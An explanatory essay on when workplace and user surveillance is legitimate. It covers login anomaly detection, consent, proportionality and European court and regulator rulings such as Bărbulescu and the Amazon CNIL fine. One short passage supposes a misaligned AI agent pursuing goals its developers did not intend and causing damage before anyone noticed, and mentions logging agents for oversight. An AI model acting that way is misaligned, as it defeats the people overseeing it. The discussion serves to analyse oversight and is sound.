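# When Is Behavioral Surveillance Legitimate? Monitoring Workers, AI Users and AI Agents for Security

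## What behavioral surveillance is and how its legitimacy is judged

Behavioral surveillance is the systematic recording and analysis of what people do, to judge or predict their conduct. Employers use it on staff, governments on officials and contractors, and online services on their customers. On a computer, it records typing, clicks, messages, logins and the movement of files. Elsewhere, it uses door badges, cameras and the location of phones or vans. Unlike a supervisor walking through an office, a surveillance system keeps a record of everyone at once, and its owner can later search that record for things nobody planned to look for when the recording began.

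The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists what software can collect from a single device: web browsing, emails and messages, documents, use of applications, screenshots, webcam images and keystrokes. Some kinds of monitoring reveal much more than others. A login record contains a time, a device, a network address and a result. Keystroke logging, which records every key a person presses and often adds screenshots, also captures passwords, a note to a doctor and an angry sentence the writer deleted before sending. The US government calls the recording of what individuals do on its own systems "user activity monitoring".

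### From a login to an alert

People see little of this material. Behavioral analytics software, also called user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), learns each user's or device's normal pattern of activity and raises an alert when activity departs from it. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, designed at the bank Wells Fargo, in enough detail to trace how it would process one person's activity. They present it as a design and do not claim that it outperforms other methods.

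Ines, a hypothetical data engineer, works for a software company in Leeds. Over the past 14 days, the company has recorded 280 login events under her name. Its software uses them to compute a baseline of six applications, two network addresses, one laptop and a 97 percent login success rate. On Tuesday she logs in as usual until 2 p.m., then flies to Lisbon for a conference. At 11:10 that night, she uses a borrowed laptop on a hotel network to sign in to eight systems she has not used in the past 14 days.

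The software turns this into numbers. The device and the address are both new for her. The hour gets a rarity score, which is the negative logarithm of the share of her past logins that fell in that hour. One is added to each hour's count so that an hour with no earlier logins does not get an infinite score. An hour with 60 of her 280 logins scores 1.6, while eleven at night, when she has never logged in, scores 5.7. The system also compares her with her peers, because a personal baseline cannot show that someone's usual behavior is unusual for the group. If the median data engineer uses seven applications, with a typical deviation of two, her fourteen put her about 2.4 standard units above the group.

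An algorithm called an isolation forest then combines the features into a score. It repeatedly picks a feature and a value at random and splits the data there, until each event is separated from the rest. Unusual events take few splits to separate. The score is 2 to the power of −h/c, where h is the average number of splits an event needed and c is the expected number for a sample of that size. With 256 events, c is about 10.2. Ines's late login, which took an average of five splits, scores 0.71, and an ordinary login that took twelve scores 0.44.

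Whether a score of 0.71 triggers an alert depends on staffing, because Ghantasala and colleagues set the threshold by the number of alerts that reviewers can handle. If the company scores 40,000 logins a day and its analysts have time to review 20, the threshold is set so that only the top 0.05 percent exceed it. The analysts will therefore receive about 20 alerts a day whether the company has five thieves or none. The share of those alerts that are correct, called precision, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the monitored population that is actually doing what the system is meant to detect.

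Other designs decide when to alert in different ways. *Trackly* (2026) uses fixed bands on its own risk scale, with an immediate alert at 0.5 or above. It also describes fixed rules such as "impossible travel", which fires when two successive logins imply a speed above 1,000 kilometers an hour. Ines's trip implies roughly 200, so that rule would not fire. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), the warning threshold varies with each user's "trust score", so two people who do the same thing on the same night may be treated differently.

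An analyst then reviews the alert, which gives her a number but no explanation. She checks the on-call schedule and finds that a data transfer failed at half past ten and that Ines fixed it. She marks the event harmless, and the software returns it to the baseline. The software excludes flagged events until an analyst clears them, so that a real intruder's activity doesn't come to count as normal. The alert might never have arisen if someone had loaded the schedule into the system beforehand. If the schedule had shown nothing, the analyst would have looked at the files Ines opened, then perhaps her messages. Monitoring that starts with limited login data can end with somebody reading private mail, and this happens at the review stage, which outsiders seldom see.

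Review protects Ines only if the reviewer can overrule the system. The ICO asks that reviewers have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that they consider factors the system left out. It also points out simpler sources of error, such as a computer that resets to the wrong time zone.

### Who comes under watch because of AI

AI has added to the demand for all this, and the demand falls on staff, users and the AI systems themselves.

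Staff at an AI company may have access to its models. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the product without the safeguards that the company runs around it. An insider could also sabotage a model by tampering with its training data or code. Security specialists call this insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access harms the organization, on purpose or by mistake. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes careless insiders from deliberate ones and adds a third type, who waits for an opportunity. Passwords and locks do little against any of them because they already have access, but a change in their behavior might reveal them.

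The worry with AI users is different, because they may ask a chatbot for help with a fraud or an attack. The company that runs the chatbot then has a full record of the conversation. Monitoring lets the company refuse the request, close the account or make a police referral, which means giving the user's identity and conversations to law enforcement on its own initiative.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers over many steps with limited human direction. It often works with the permissions of the person who started it, and faster than that person can follow. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. Some of the tools for monitoring agents already exist. The "users" in the login system of Ghantasala and colleagues, for example, include automated services. Logging an agent can expose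 people's private lives even though the agent is a program. If it sorts someone's inbox, its log will be full of that person's correspondence.

### Lawful, justified, accepted

When people call monitoring legitimate, they may mean that it is lawful, that it is justified on balance, or that those under it accept it. The political theorist David Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), describes a similar split between professions. Lawyers mean legal validity, philosophers mean that the rules behind a power can be morally justified, and social scientists, following Max Weber, have mostly meant that people believe the power is rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes more broadly between a normative concept, under which power must meet some standard, and a descriptive one, which concerns what people think of that power.

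Surveillance can be legitimate in one sense but not in another: it may be lawful, accepted by the people monitored, or justified. Suppose a design firm takes a screenshot of every employee's screen every five minutes to find out who is leaking drawings to a competitor. Local law requires only that the firm give notice, which it does, so the practice is lawful. The staff accept it because they saw the same at their last jobs. But the practice is hard to justify, because it captures everything else on everyone's screens, when all the drawings are on one server whose access log would show who opened the leaked files. If the firm switches to the log but forgets to give notice, its practice becomes easier to justify but is no longer lawful. If the staff then find out and walk out in protest, it is no longer accepted either.

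Beetham thinks Weber's version misdirects researchers, because if power is legitimate whenever people believe it is, a skillful publicity campaign can make it legitimate. His own account has three levels. Power must conform to established rules, the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and the subordinate share, and the subordinate must have shown consent through some act. *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, from the governance research center GSDRC, includes a table of how each level can fail without the others: breach of the rules, a gap between rules and beliefs, and withdrawal of consent. Beetham was writing mainly about states, but his objection also applies to workplaces. A survey in which most staff call the monitoring fine is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems, especially when they know little about what the software records. It would be better to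 compare what the system does with what the staff think an employer may do.

### Why an employee's consent is weak

European data protection law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The law requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis for doing so, and consent is one such basis. Others include a legal duty and the employer's own legitimate interests. Notice tells people what will happen without asking for their consent.

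The requirement that consent be "freely" given is hard to meet at work. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, the European Data Protection Board (2020) says an employee can rarely refuse an employer's request without fear, or real risk, of suffering for it. The Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, concludes that consent cannot be the basis for most processing of data at work. It allows an exception when refusing has no adverse consequences, such as when a film crew comes to an office and employees who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. The ICO similarly accepts fingerprint entry if staff who decline get a swipe card and suffer no disadvantage.

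Security monitoring can hardly meet that condition, partly because staff may fear for their jobs if they refuse. It also can't be optional, because people planning to steal something would be the first to opt out. An employer that wants to catch insiders therefore has to monitor people who would refuse, and has to justify the monitoring on some ground other than consent.

Others give workers' consent more weight than the European view does. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy in the Workplace*, employers must generally obtain meaningful consent unless an exception applies. For Beetham, an act such as signing a contract helps to confer legitimacy whatever the motive, including self-interest. A signature on a monitoring policy can therefore count as consent in his sense but provide no legal basis under the European view. The European view seems sounder for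 this purpose, because a signature that everyone must give to keep their job is almost no evidence of whether they mind being monitored. According to the European Data Protection Board, even valid consent does not excuse collecting data that the stated purpose does not need.

### The four steps of proportionality

Without consent, the argument usually turns on proportionality. The UK Supreme Court puts the test as four questions:

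1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served instead?
4. Given all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

According to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), Lord Reed, one of the court's judges, worded the third question more fully, asking whether a milder measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim. This condition matters because someone can nearly always imagine a gentler method that works less well.

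The ICO gives a simple example to which these steps can be applied. An employer discovers that a few remote workers started later than their timesheets showed, so it installs software that lets senior managers view automatic webcam images to check who is at work. Accurate timesheets are a real but modest aim, and it is debatable whether the measure passes even the first step. It passes the second more easily, because the images help show whether someone is at work. It fails the third because the employer could instead check when people log on to its system and let them explain any discrepancy, as the ICO recommends. Someone could log on without starting work, but that loophole does not defeat the purpose. The fourth step would also go against the employer, because the software intrudes on the homes and families of all the remote staff when only a few people were late.

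In harder cases, most of the dispute is about the third and fourth steps. The third depends on how well the alternatives work, which the employer usually knows better than the worker or the judge. The fourth requires weighing things that have no common unit, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.

### Purpose, secrecy and the chilling effect

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. In an example from the ICO, an employer records which office network sockets are in use to see whether it has enough desks. It should not use those records to measure performance without finding a new legal basis and showing that the new use is necessary and proportionate. Employers are constantly tempted to reuse data because they already have it. Gelman and colleagues name productivity, misuse of company equipment and insider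 threat as the three main purposes of monitoring employees, and one log can often serve all three. The gradual slide from one purpose to another is usually called "function creep".

Behavioral analytics is hard to reconcile with the ICO's guidance that employers should not monitor "just in case", because a baseline requires weeks of data about people whom nobody suspects. A defender can answer that the data had a definite purpose from the start, which was to detect unusual access. That answer is much stronger for login times than for the content of messages, and it no longer applies once a manager asks the security team who starts work late, because that is a different purpose.

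Monitoring is open when people know about it and covert when it is designed so that they do not. The ICO would allow covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime where a warning would spoil the investigation. Even then, senior management would have to approve it, and it would have to be narrowly targeted and as brief as possible. Much workplace monitoring falls between the two, as when a staff handbook warns that the company "may monitor" its systems but ordinary staff do not know what that means in practice. Security teams have a fair reason to keep their alert thresholds secret, since a thief who knew them could stay just under them, but this does not justify hiding what kinds of data they collect or why.

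Open monitoring can do harm through a chilling effect, which occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or reporting because they are or may be watched. Ines, knowing about the log, might put off an email to her union representative or decide against looking up a symptom at lunch. This can happen even if nobody reads the log, as long as she thinks somebody could. Covert monitoring has no such effect while it stays secret. Once people discover it, they have reason to wonder what else they have not been told, and a new notice from the same employer may not reassure them.

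## Bărbulescu v. Romania: the European human rights test for reading employees' messages

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has failed to respect that right, and has applied it to workplaces since the 1990s. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the court set a low bar for what counts as an intrusion. Lynette Copland was personal assistant to the principal of a state-run college in Wales. The college checked her phone bills, the websites she visited, and the times and addresses of her emails. According to the British government, nobody listened to her calls or read her emails.

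The Court still ruled in her favor. It held that the numbers a person dials are an "integral element" of the communication, and that collecting and storing records of them without her knowledge interfered with her rights even if the college never used them against her. She had received no warning, so she could reasonably expect her calls to be private. According to the Court's factsheet *Surveillance at workplace* (2022), the interference was unlawful because no British law regulated such monitoring at the time. The judges left open when monitoring might be justified.

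This raised the question of whether an employer could remove its staff's expectation of privacy on its equipment just by forbidding private use. The Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, considered such a ban at a Romanian company in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

### Forty-five pages of messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in the company's Bucharest office. He already had a personal Yahoo Messenger account, and at his employer's request he opened another to answer customers' questions. In December 2006 he had signed a copy of the company's rules, which prohibited all personal use of its computers and phones but did not mention monitoring. On July 3, 2007, the office circulated a notice saying that a colleague had lost her job, partly for using the internet, phone and photocopier privately. The notice included the warning "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and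 punished!" He signed it sometime between July 3 and July 13. From July 5 to July 13, the company recorded his messages in real time.

At 4:30 p.m. on July 13, the company summoned Bărbulescu and showed him charts indicating that he had used the internet more than his colleagues. He replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. At 5:20 it summoned him again, with 45 pages of transcript that included his messages to his fiancée and his brother. Some of the messages were intimate, and five had come from his personal account. He answered that the company had committed a crime by breaching the secrecy of his correspondence. The company dismissed him on August 1.

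The Bucharest County Court upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal. It reasoned that reading the messages was the only way to check his claim that he had been advising customers. The Court of Appeal recited the European principles on monitoring, including necessity, transparency and proportionality, and declared that the company had struck a fair balance. Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because the company owned the computers and the connection. In January 2016 a smaller chamber of the Strasbourg court also found against him, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision on September 5, 2017, by eleven votes to six.

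### Why the ban did not end his privacy

The judges doubted whether Bărbulescu could reasonably have expected privacy under such strict rules, but left the question open. They held that Article 8 applied either way, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero." In the Court's case law, private life includes forming relationships with others, and most people have much of their opportunity to do that at work. The Convention also protects "correspondence" without requiring that it be private, so the protection covers messages sent from an employer's computer. The company could forbid private messages and discipline someone who sent them, but it still had to justify reading them. Even the six dissenters agreed that Article 8 applied, though some did so with hesitation.

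The Convention binds states, but Bărbulescu's employer was a private company, so the Court asked whether Romania's courts had adequately protected him against it. The Court gave states wide freedom over how to provide that protection, partly because European practice varied. Only six of the 34 countries surveyed had explicit rules on workplace privacy. The Court still required national courts to weigh six factors.

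### The six factors applied

The first factor is notice. An employer should normally tell staff in advance that it may monitor them and clearly explain what the monitoring involves. The Romanian courts never established whether Bărbulescu had signed the July notice before the recording began. Even if he had, he would have learned from it only that the company would watch for misconduct, with no indication that managers might read what he wrote.

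The Court also considers the extent of the monitoring. It distinguishes the flow of communications (who writes to whom, and when) from their content, and looks at whether the employer takes all messages or only some, for how long, and how many people see the results. The company recorded everything for nine days, including content, and printed it. Neither Romanian court considered how extensive the monitoring was. Bărbulescu told the Court that all his colleagues had been able to see the transcript because the office had a single printer, but he offered no proof, and the Court set the claim aside.

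An employer also needs legitimate reasons for monitoring, and stronger ones for reading messages than for logging their flow. The County Court had mentioned the risks of damage to computer systems, liability for illegal activity online and leaks of trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these examples "theoretical" because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them, which left only the suspicion that he was chatting at work.

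The Romanian courts had not sufficiently examined whether the company could have used less intrusive means to learn what it needed, without reading the full text of the messages. It probably could have, because the charts already showed how much time Bărbulescu spent online. A list of the people he wrote to would also have helped considerably to test his claim that they were customers, since one was his brother.

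The Court then considers the consequences of the monitoring for the employee and whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose. Bărbulescu was dismissed, which was the most severe sanction available, and neither Romanian court had considered how severe this was.

The last factor is safeguards, particularly that an employer should not be able to open the content of messages unless the employee knew beforehand that it might. The order of events on July 13 matters here because if managers read the messages only after Bărbulescu denied private use, they were at least checking a specific claim. But the transcript appeared fifty minutes after the first summons, and no Romanian court had determined whether managers had already read it when they asked him to explain himself.

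The employer's reasons, the availability of less intrusive means and the consequences for the employee closely resemble the ordinary steps of a proportionality test. Notice and safeguards add to that test because they concern whether the employee could have known about the monitoring and done anything about it. The Court also required that a monitored employee be able to bring all six factors before a judge.

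Bărbulescu himself gained little. The Court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect him, but it did not rule that the company had no right to dismiss him. He had asked for about 60,000 euros in lost wages and 200,000 euros for other harm, saying that he could not find another job and that his fiancée had left him. Ten years after the dismissal, he received 1,365 euros for costs.

### The dissenters

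The six dissenting judges thought the majority had examined too little of Romanian law. Besides going to the employment courts, an employee could file a criminal complaint for breach of the secrecy of correspondence, use a data protection law that had its own regulator and a right to damages, or bring an ordinary civil claim. Of these, Bărbulescu had tried only the criminal complaint, and he had not challenged the prosecutors' refusal to pursue it. The dissenters argued that a country with all these remedies should not be found at fault just because an employment court, when deciding whether a dismissal was valid, did not also do the work of a privacy regulator.

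They also thought the Romanian courts had weighed the interests well enough. The monitoring was brief, only people involved in the disciplinary case saw the messages, and Bărbulescu had given a false account of them, which broke the trust between him and his employer. In their view, the ban on private use implied that the company might check.

The point about other remedies is stronger than the argument from the ban. Employees can learn from a ban on private messages that they may be punished for sending them, but not that someone will read what they write to a fiancée. The dissenters also counted against Bărbulescu his own statement that only knowing about the monitoring would have stopped him from using the computer privately. If so, a clear warning would have stopped him without anyone having to read his messages.

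### Hidden cameras in a supermarket

Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber adapted the factors to video and found for the state by fourteen votes to three. Monthly stock losses at a supermarket in Barcelona province had grown from 7,780 euros in February 2009 to 24,614 euros in June. On June 15 the manager installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and told the staff about them. He also hid cameras above the checkouts without telling the staff or their representatives. Within ten days the footage had shown cashiers scanning items, canceling the purchases and letting customers or colleagues leave with the goods. The company dismissed fourteen employees, five of whom took the case to Strasbourg.

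Spanish law required the company to inform people before filming them. The Spanish courts held that a breach of this duty might lead to a fine but did not affect the dismissals, because the filming was justified and proportionate.

The Grand Chamber accepted most of this. It reasoned that employees can expect a great deal of privacy in a toilet or changing room, a good deal in a closed office, and much less at a checkout in front of customers. The filming lasted ten days, and only three people saw the footage before the employees learned of it. The company used the footage only to find and discipline those responsible. The company had reason to suspect that several employees were stealing together, and warning any of them might have defeated the purpose of the investigation. The Court said that notice was "just one of the criteria", but that the other safeguards mattered more without it,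 and that only an overriding need to protect significant interests could excuse its absence. It also said that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing could not justify secret filming.

In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*, Bregiannis and Chatzinikolaou (2019) describe the result as weakening the protection of employees' privacy. The two cases differ partly in their facts, because filming a till is less intrusive than reading intimate messages, and theft on that scale is a better reason for monitoring than personal chat. But the test itself also became looser. In *Bărbulescu*, safeguards meant in particular that an employer could not access the content of messages without prior notice. In the 2019 version, they "may take the form" of information to staff or their representatives, a declaration to an independent body, or the possibility of making a complaint. The Court also treated a thin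 examination of less intrusive alternatives as regrettable, whereas a similar failing had counted toward a violation two years earlier. And it counted against the employees that they had not complained to the data protection agency or sued for damages. The dissenters in 2017 had argued something close to this, and three of them sat in the later case and voted with the majority.

Judges De Gaetano, Yudkivska and Grozev dissented. They wrote that advance notice was the only specific protection Spanish law offered against such filming, and that the Spanish courts had treated its absence as irrelevant. In their view, a warning about the cameras would have been enough to stop further theft, and the company should have gone to the police to find out who was responsible for past losses. They also objected that a "reasonable suspicion" requirement protects nobody if the employer alone decides whether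 the suspicion exists, and may do so after the filming. They wanted a third party to verify the suspicion, as happens with secret surveillance in criminal cases.

Their demand for verification seems right. It would have taken the company little effort, since an outsider could have inspected its existing stock and sales figures, and it would have kept the secrecy that the investigation needed. Their claim that the police should have handled everything is harder to accept, because an employer also has to decide whom it can keep at the tills. The till receipts showed many purchases canceled without payment, so the company could have begun with the tills that had the most cancellations. It would still have needed some way to see whether the goods left the shop.

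### Location data and the return of the phone bill

Later judgments have applied the factors to records that contain no messages. The Court's factsheet summarizes *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (December 2022), about a medical representative who lost his job over data from a GPS device in his company car. He knew about the device, which measured the distances he drove for work and on private journeys. The Court found no violation, largely because the Portuguese appeal court had considered only the distances, which limited the intrusion to what the company needed to control its spending.

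The company in *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025) also wanted to know where an employee had been, but it used phone records. Petro Guyvan used one mobile phone for work and private calls, and his employer deducted the cost of private roaming from his salary. In 2015 it noticed roaming charges on days when the attendance register showed him at work. It asked the phone operator for thirteen months of records, including the country, time and other party's number for his calls and texts. It later dismissed him for absence. Ukrainian courts at three levels rejected his complaint, holding that none of this was his personal data.

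The Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed. A person's location on a given date and the people he contacts are personal data, even when the employer pays the bill and never sees the content. The company was entitled to billing details to decide who should pay for which call, but it had requested them in order to find out where the employee was, which was an unrelated purpose. It also received the phone numbers, which it did not need even for that. The Court left it to the Ukrainian courts to judge whether the company was justified, and found a violation because those courts had never applied the *Bărbulescu* factors.

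The judgment makes purpose limitation a firmer part of the test, but the Court has not treated every change of purpose as a violation. In *Adomaitis v. Lithuania*, also from 2022, investigators who suspected a prison governor of corruption intercepted his phone calls for a year and dropped the case for lack of evidence. His superiors were then allowed to use the recordings in the disciplinary proceedings that ended in his dismissal. According to the factsheet, the Court found no violation, giving weight to his position and the seriousness of the suspected acts.

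The outcome of these cases depends heavily on how the national courts reasoned. Romania and Ukraine lost because their courts skipped most of the weighing of competing interests, while Spain and Portugal won because their courts had done it, though the Spanish courts did so imperfectly. The case law therefore gives clearer guidance on how judges must reason than on what employers may do.

### When software does the reading

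None of these cases involved software that analyzes everyone's activity all the time and shows an analyst only the few events it flags, but some of their reasoning still applies. The Court held in *Copland* that storing phone records is an interference even when nobody uses them. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps weeks of login history to build a baseline has to justify keeping it, even if no analyst ever opens it.

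*López Ribalda* offers limited support for an employer's argument that software which scans messages and keeps nothing does not interfere with private life. The Court recalled there that watching a public place through a camera that does not record is not in itself an interference, but an inbox is not a public place, and behavioral analytics cannot work without keeping a baseline.

Under the Bărbulescu factors, an automated scan is less intrusive because few people see the results, but more intrusive because it covers every message from every employee with no end date. The Court has not said which of these matters more, or whether software that processes a message's text has "accessed" its content, which would require the employer to have weightier reasons.

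A bigger difficulty is that the supermarket had evidence of theft before it hid the cameras, whereas a company that scans for insiders is still looking for grounds to suspect someone. Its reasons are the general risks that the Grand Chamber called theoretical in *Bărbulescu*. Read strictly, that passage would rule out routine scanning of message content. It probably doesn't go that far, because the Court was criticizing the close monitoring of one man's conversations, and it later accepted continuous GPS tracking that served a general interest in controlling costs. However, that tracking was disclosed, and the Portuguese court had considered only the distances travelled. An employer that announces its monitoring and logs only access to sensitive files is in a similar position, but one that runs every private message through a classifier would have to show why the access log was not enough.

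## Keyloggers, scanners and activity scores before European courts and regulators

The European Court of Human Rights judges states, usually years after the event, and seldom has to rule on a particular monitoring tool. National labor courts and data protection regulators rule on particular tools more often, and sometimes examine details as small as the seconds between two barcode scans. They apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, or earlier national laws. Labor courts usually hear a case only after someone has lost a job. Regulators can inspect a workplace on their own initiative and fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

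### A keylogger and a week to object

In April 2015, a German IT company gave its staff access to a network and told them by email that it would log all internet traffic and the use of its systems. The company said it would store the records permanently to prevent misuse and gave anyone who disagreed one week to say so, according to Neumann's *The Federal Labour Court on data collected by keyloggers*. The company then installed software on a web developer's work computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots.

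The employer concluded from these files that the developer spent a substantial part of his working hours on private business. He admitted programming a computer game, mostly during breaks, and handling emails for his father's company. The employer dismissed him without notice. He sued and won in the lower courts, and on July 27, 2017, the Federal Labor Court rejected the employer's appeal. The ruling came shortly before the Grand Chamber decided *Bărbulescu* (Schreiner 2018, *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*).

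The company had no specific suspicion. *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), a German news summary, reports that an employer may secretly use a keylogger only if concrete facts suggest that the particular employee has committed a crime or another serious breach of duty. A general worry that staff misuse the internet is far from enough. The court said the company had acted "ins Blaue hinein", roughly "on the off chance".

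The email did not help the company either. The developer's silence during the week for objections was not consent, and someone told that a company logs "internet traffic" would hardly guess that it also records every keystroke. TLfDI's *Keine Kündigung infolge illegaler Überwachung des PC!* (2017), a press release from Thuringia's data protection authority, gives a version more favorable to the employer, in which the company had told staff about the keylogger and the screenshots. The court nevertheless treated the surveillance as covert.

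German courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence only if using it in court would itself violate the person's constitutional rights, which include control over information about oneself. Here the intrusion was severe because a keylogger also collects passwords, card numbers and PINs, so the court excluded the files. The remaining evidence, the developer's own admissions, did not justify dismissing him without a prior warning.

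A month earlier, the same court had shown that employers can meet the suspicion requirement (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *Außerordentliche Kündigung*, 2017). An employer had hired a detective to find out whether an employee on sick leave was working for a competitor. The court held that such covert surveillance can be lawful if it serves to investigate a concrete suspicion of a serious breach.

The protection also has limits when monitoring is open. In June 2023, the court allowed an employer to use footage from a signposted camera at a factory gate to prove that a worker had left before a shift for which he was paid. The judges said that even if the filming broke data protection rules, evidence of deliberate misconduct would normally still be admissible. An employer that monitors openly but excessively may therefore be fined and still win a dismissal case.

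### Three indicators from a warehouse scanner

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, examined one system in more detail than any labor court had. In November 2019, its inspectors visited two Amazon warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, after press reports about the company's practices. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, the two sites had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. Workers who received, stored, picked or packed goods carried handheld scanners that gave them instructions and read barcodes. Amazon derived 43 quality indicators from the scans, and supervisors could look up any worker's data from the past 31 days.

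On December 27, 2023, CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique 32 million euros. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators that the regulator considered unlawful in themselves. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on December 23, 2025, that all three were lawful.

| Indicator | What triggers it | CNIL's objection | The Conseil d'État's answer |
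|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between scans of two items during storage | It follows a worker's actions to the second | It points to likely storage errors and does not dictate a pace |
| "Idle time" | No scan for ten minutes or more during a task done with the scanner | Workers may have to justify every interruption | It records only long gaps and does not govern statutory breaks |
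| "Latency under ten minutes" | No scan for one to ten minutes, at the start or end of a shift or break | Even very short pauses come under scrutiny | It covers only the moments around scheduled breaks |

Amazon had serious arguments. A worker who stores an item in under 1.25 seconds has probably not inspected it or checked the shelf, so the speed indicator was meant to slow people down. A long gap between scans may mean that equipment has failed or someone needs help. Supervisors cannot personally check whether thousands of people are at their stations. In a public statement, Amazon called such systems an industry standard and said they served safety, quality and efficiency.

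CNIL accepted that the business needed to track goods and staff closely, but objected that Amazon already had many other real-time indicators for quality and safety, and could assess people from weekly totals. It also looked at how Amazon used the gaps. Amazon defended measuring them partly as a way to find faults in the supply chain, but it also used them to assess workers. According to Wolters Kluwer, a worker could receive an "awareness letter" for too much idle time, or if weekly performance fell by more than 10 percent, and disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

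During the proceedings, Amazon offered to drop the speed indicator, raise the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes and cut data storage from 31 days to 7. These offers suggest that the warehouses could run without the original settings, though a company facing a large fine may offer changes that would hurt its operations.

### Why the fine survived at half its size

The Conseil d'État reduced the fine to 15 million euros. According to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the court network ACA-Europe, the court found that the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required, and did not excessively harm the workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. But it agreed with CNIL that Amazon had kept too much data for too long. The company had stored every indicator for 31 days and used the records to reassign staff, coach them, plan shifts and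 write appraisals, without showing that each purpose required each indicator for that long. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court called this "serious negligence".

The fine also covered failings that Amazon did not contest. Until April 2020, it did not properly inform temporary workers about how it used their data. It also had not told staff or visitors enough about its cameras, and several people viewed the footage through a shared account with a weak password.

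CNIL and the court disagreed mainly about how to measure the intrusion. CNIL considered the combined effect of the indicators, which it said put workers under continuous pressure. The court considered when each indicator produced a signal, and was reassured that this happened only in limited circumstances. A signal after ten minutes without a scan does tell a supervisor much less than a live feed of someone's movements. But a scanner can detect a gap of 1.25 seconds only by timing every scan, so the detailed record exists even when no signal appears. With a month of such records, a manager can reconstruct a worker's days almost minute by minute.

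The limit on storage therefore achieves much of what CNIL wanted to achieve by banning the indicators. In behavioral analytics, an employer has a better reason to keep a baseline than Amazon had to keep idle times, but it would still have to explain why it needs each type of data, and why it needs 60 days of it if 14 would be enough.

### Idle mice and missing logins

Amazon's indicators came from scans that workers had to make as part of their tasks, whereas office software can only estimate whether someone is working. On December 19, 2024, CNIL fined a small real estate company 40,000 euros over a program the company had installed on some remote workers' computers. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* reports that the program tracked working time from September 2021 to October 2022 and detected inactivity from mouse and keyboard use. It recorded an inactive period when someone used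 neither for a set time, which Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025) puts at 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct pay for these periods if the employee neither explained them nor made up the time.

The program also took regular screenshots, which could capture private emails, chat messages and passwords. As Hogan Lovells describes, it counted the time staff spent on websites the company had classed as productive or unproductive. In the office, two cameras continuously recorded video and sound, including in a break area, supposedly to prevent damage to property.

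The company answered that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had explained the software to staff orally, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, a news brief. CNIL did not accept an oral explanation without a written record. The short duration might have reduced the harm, but it could not have made the software measure working time accurately. An employee who spends 15 minutes on the phone with a buyer is working, but the program would record inactivity. Such a score fails the second step of the proportionality test because it has too little connection with the working time it is supposed to show, and a milder version would have the same defect.

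A Dutch court made the same point about login times in 2026. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* describes the case of a finance and IT manager at EControls Europe, a technology company in Delfgauw. After his partner fell seriously ill, he worked from home more often with the company's agreement, partly to care for his young children. His appraisals were positive, and he got a raise early in 2026. Then the company received two routine reminders about overdue paperwork, one from its accountant and one from the national statistics office. Without asking him about them, it analyzed his login and logout times from January 20 to February 20, counted about 29 missing hours, and dismissed him on February 23.

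On July 7, the District Court of The Hague set the dismissal aside. The reminders did not concern his hours, so they gave the company no concrete reason to investigate his hours. Its new work-from-home policy did not make clear that it might use login data in this way. The court recalculated the gap as about 27 hours, or a little over an hour per working day. His job included planning, supervision and phone calls, so the court thought offline work could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. act legal's *Covert Monitoring of Employees Can Prove Costly for Employers* adds that four and a half weeks was too short a period to establish a pattern.

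The company had to pay about 84,000 euros: 60,000 in fair compensation, 11,544.34 for ending the contract without proper notice, and 12,462.68 as a statutory transition payment. The Dutch court treated the unlawful collection of the data as one reason to find the investigation unconvincing, but it did not exclude the data as the German judges had.

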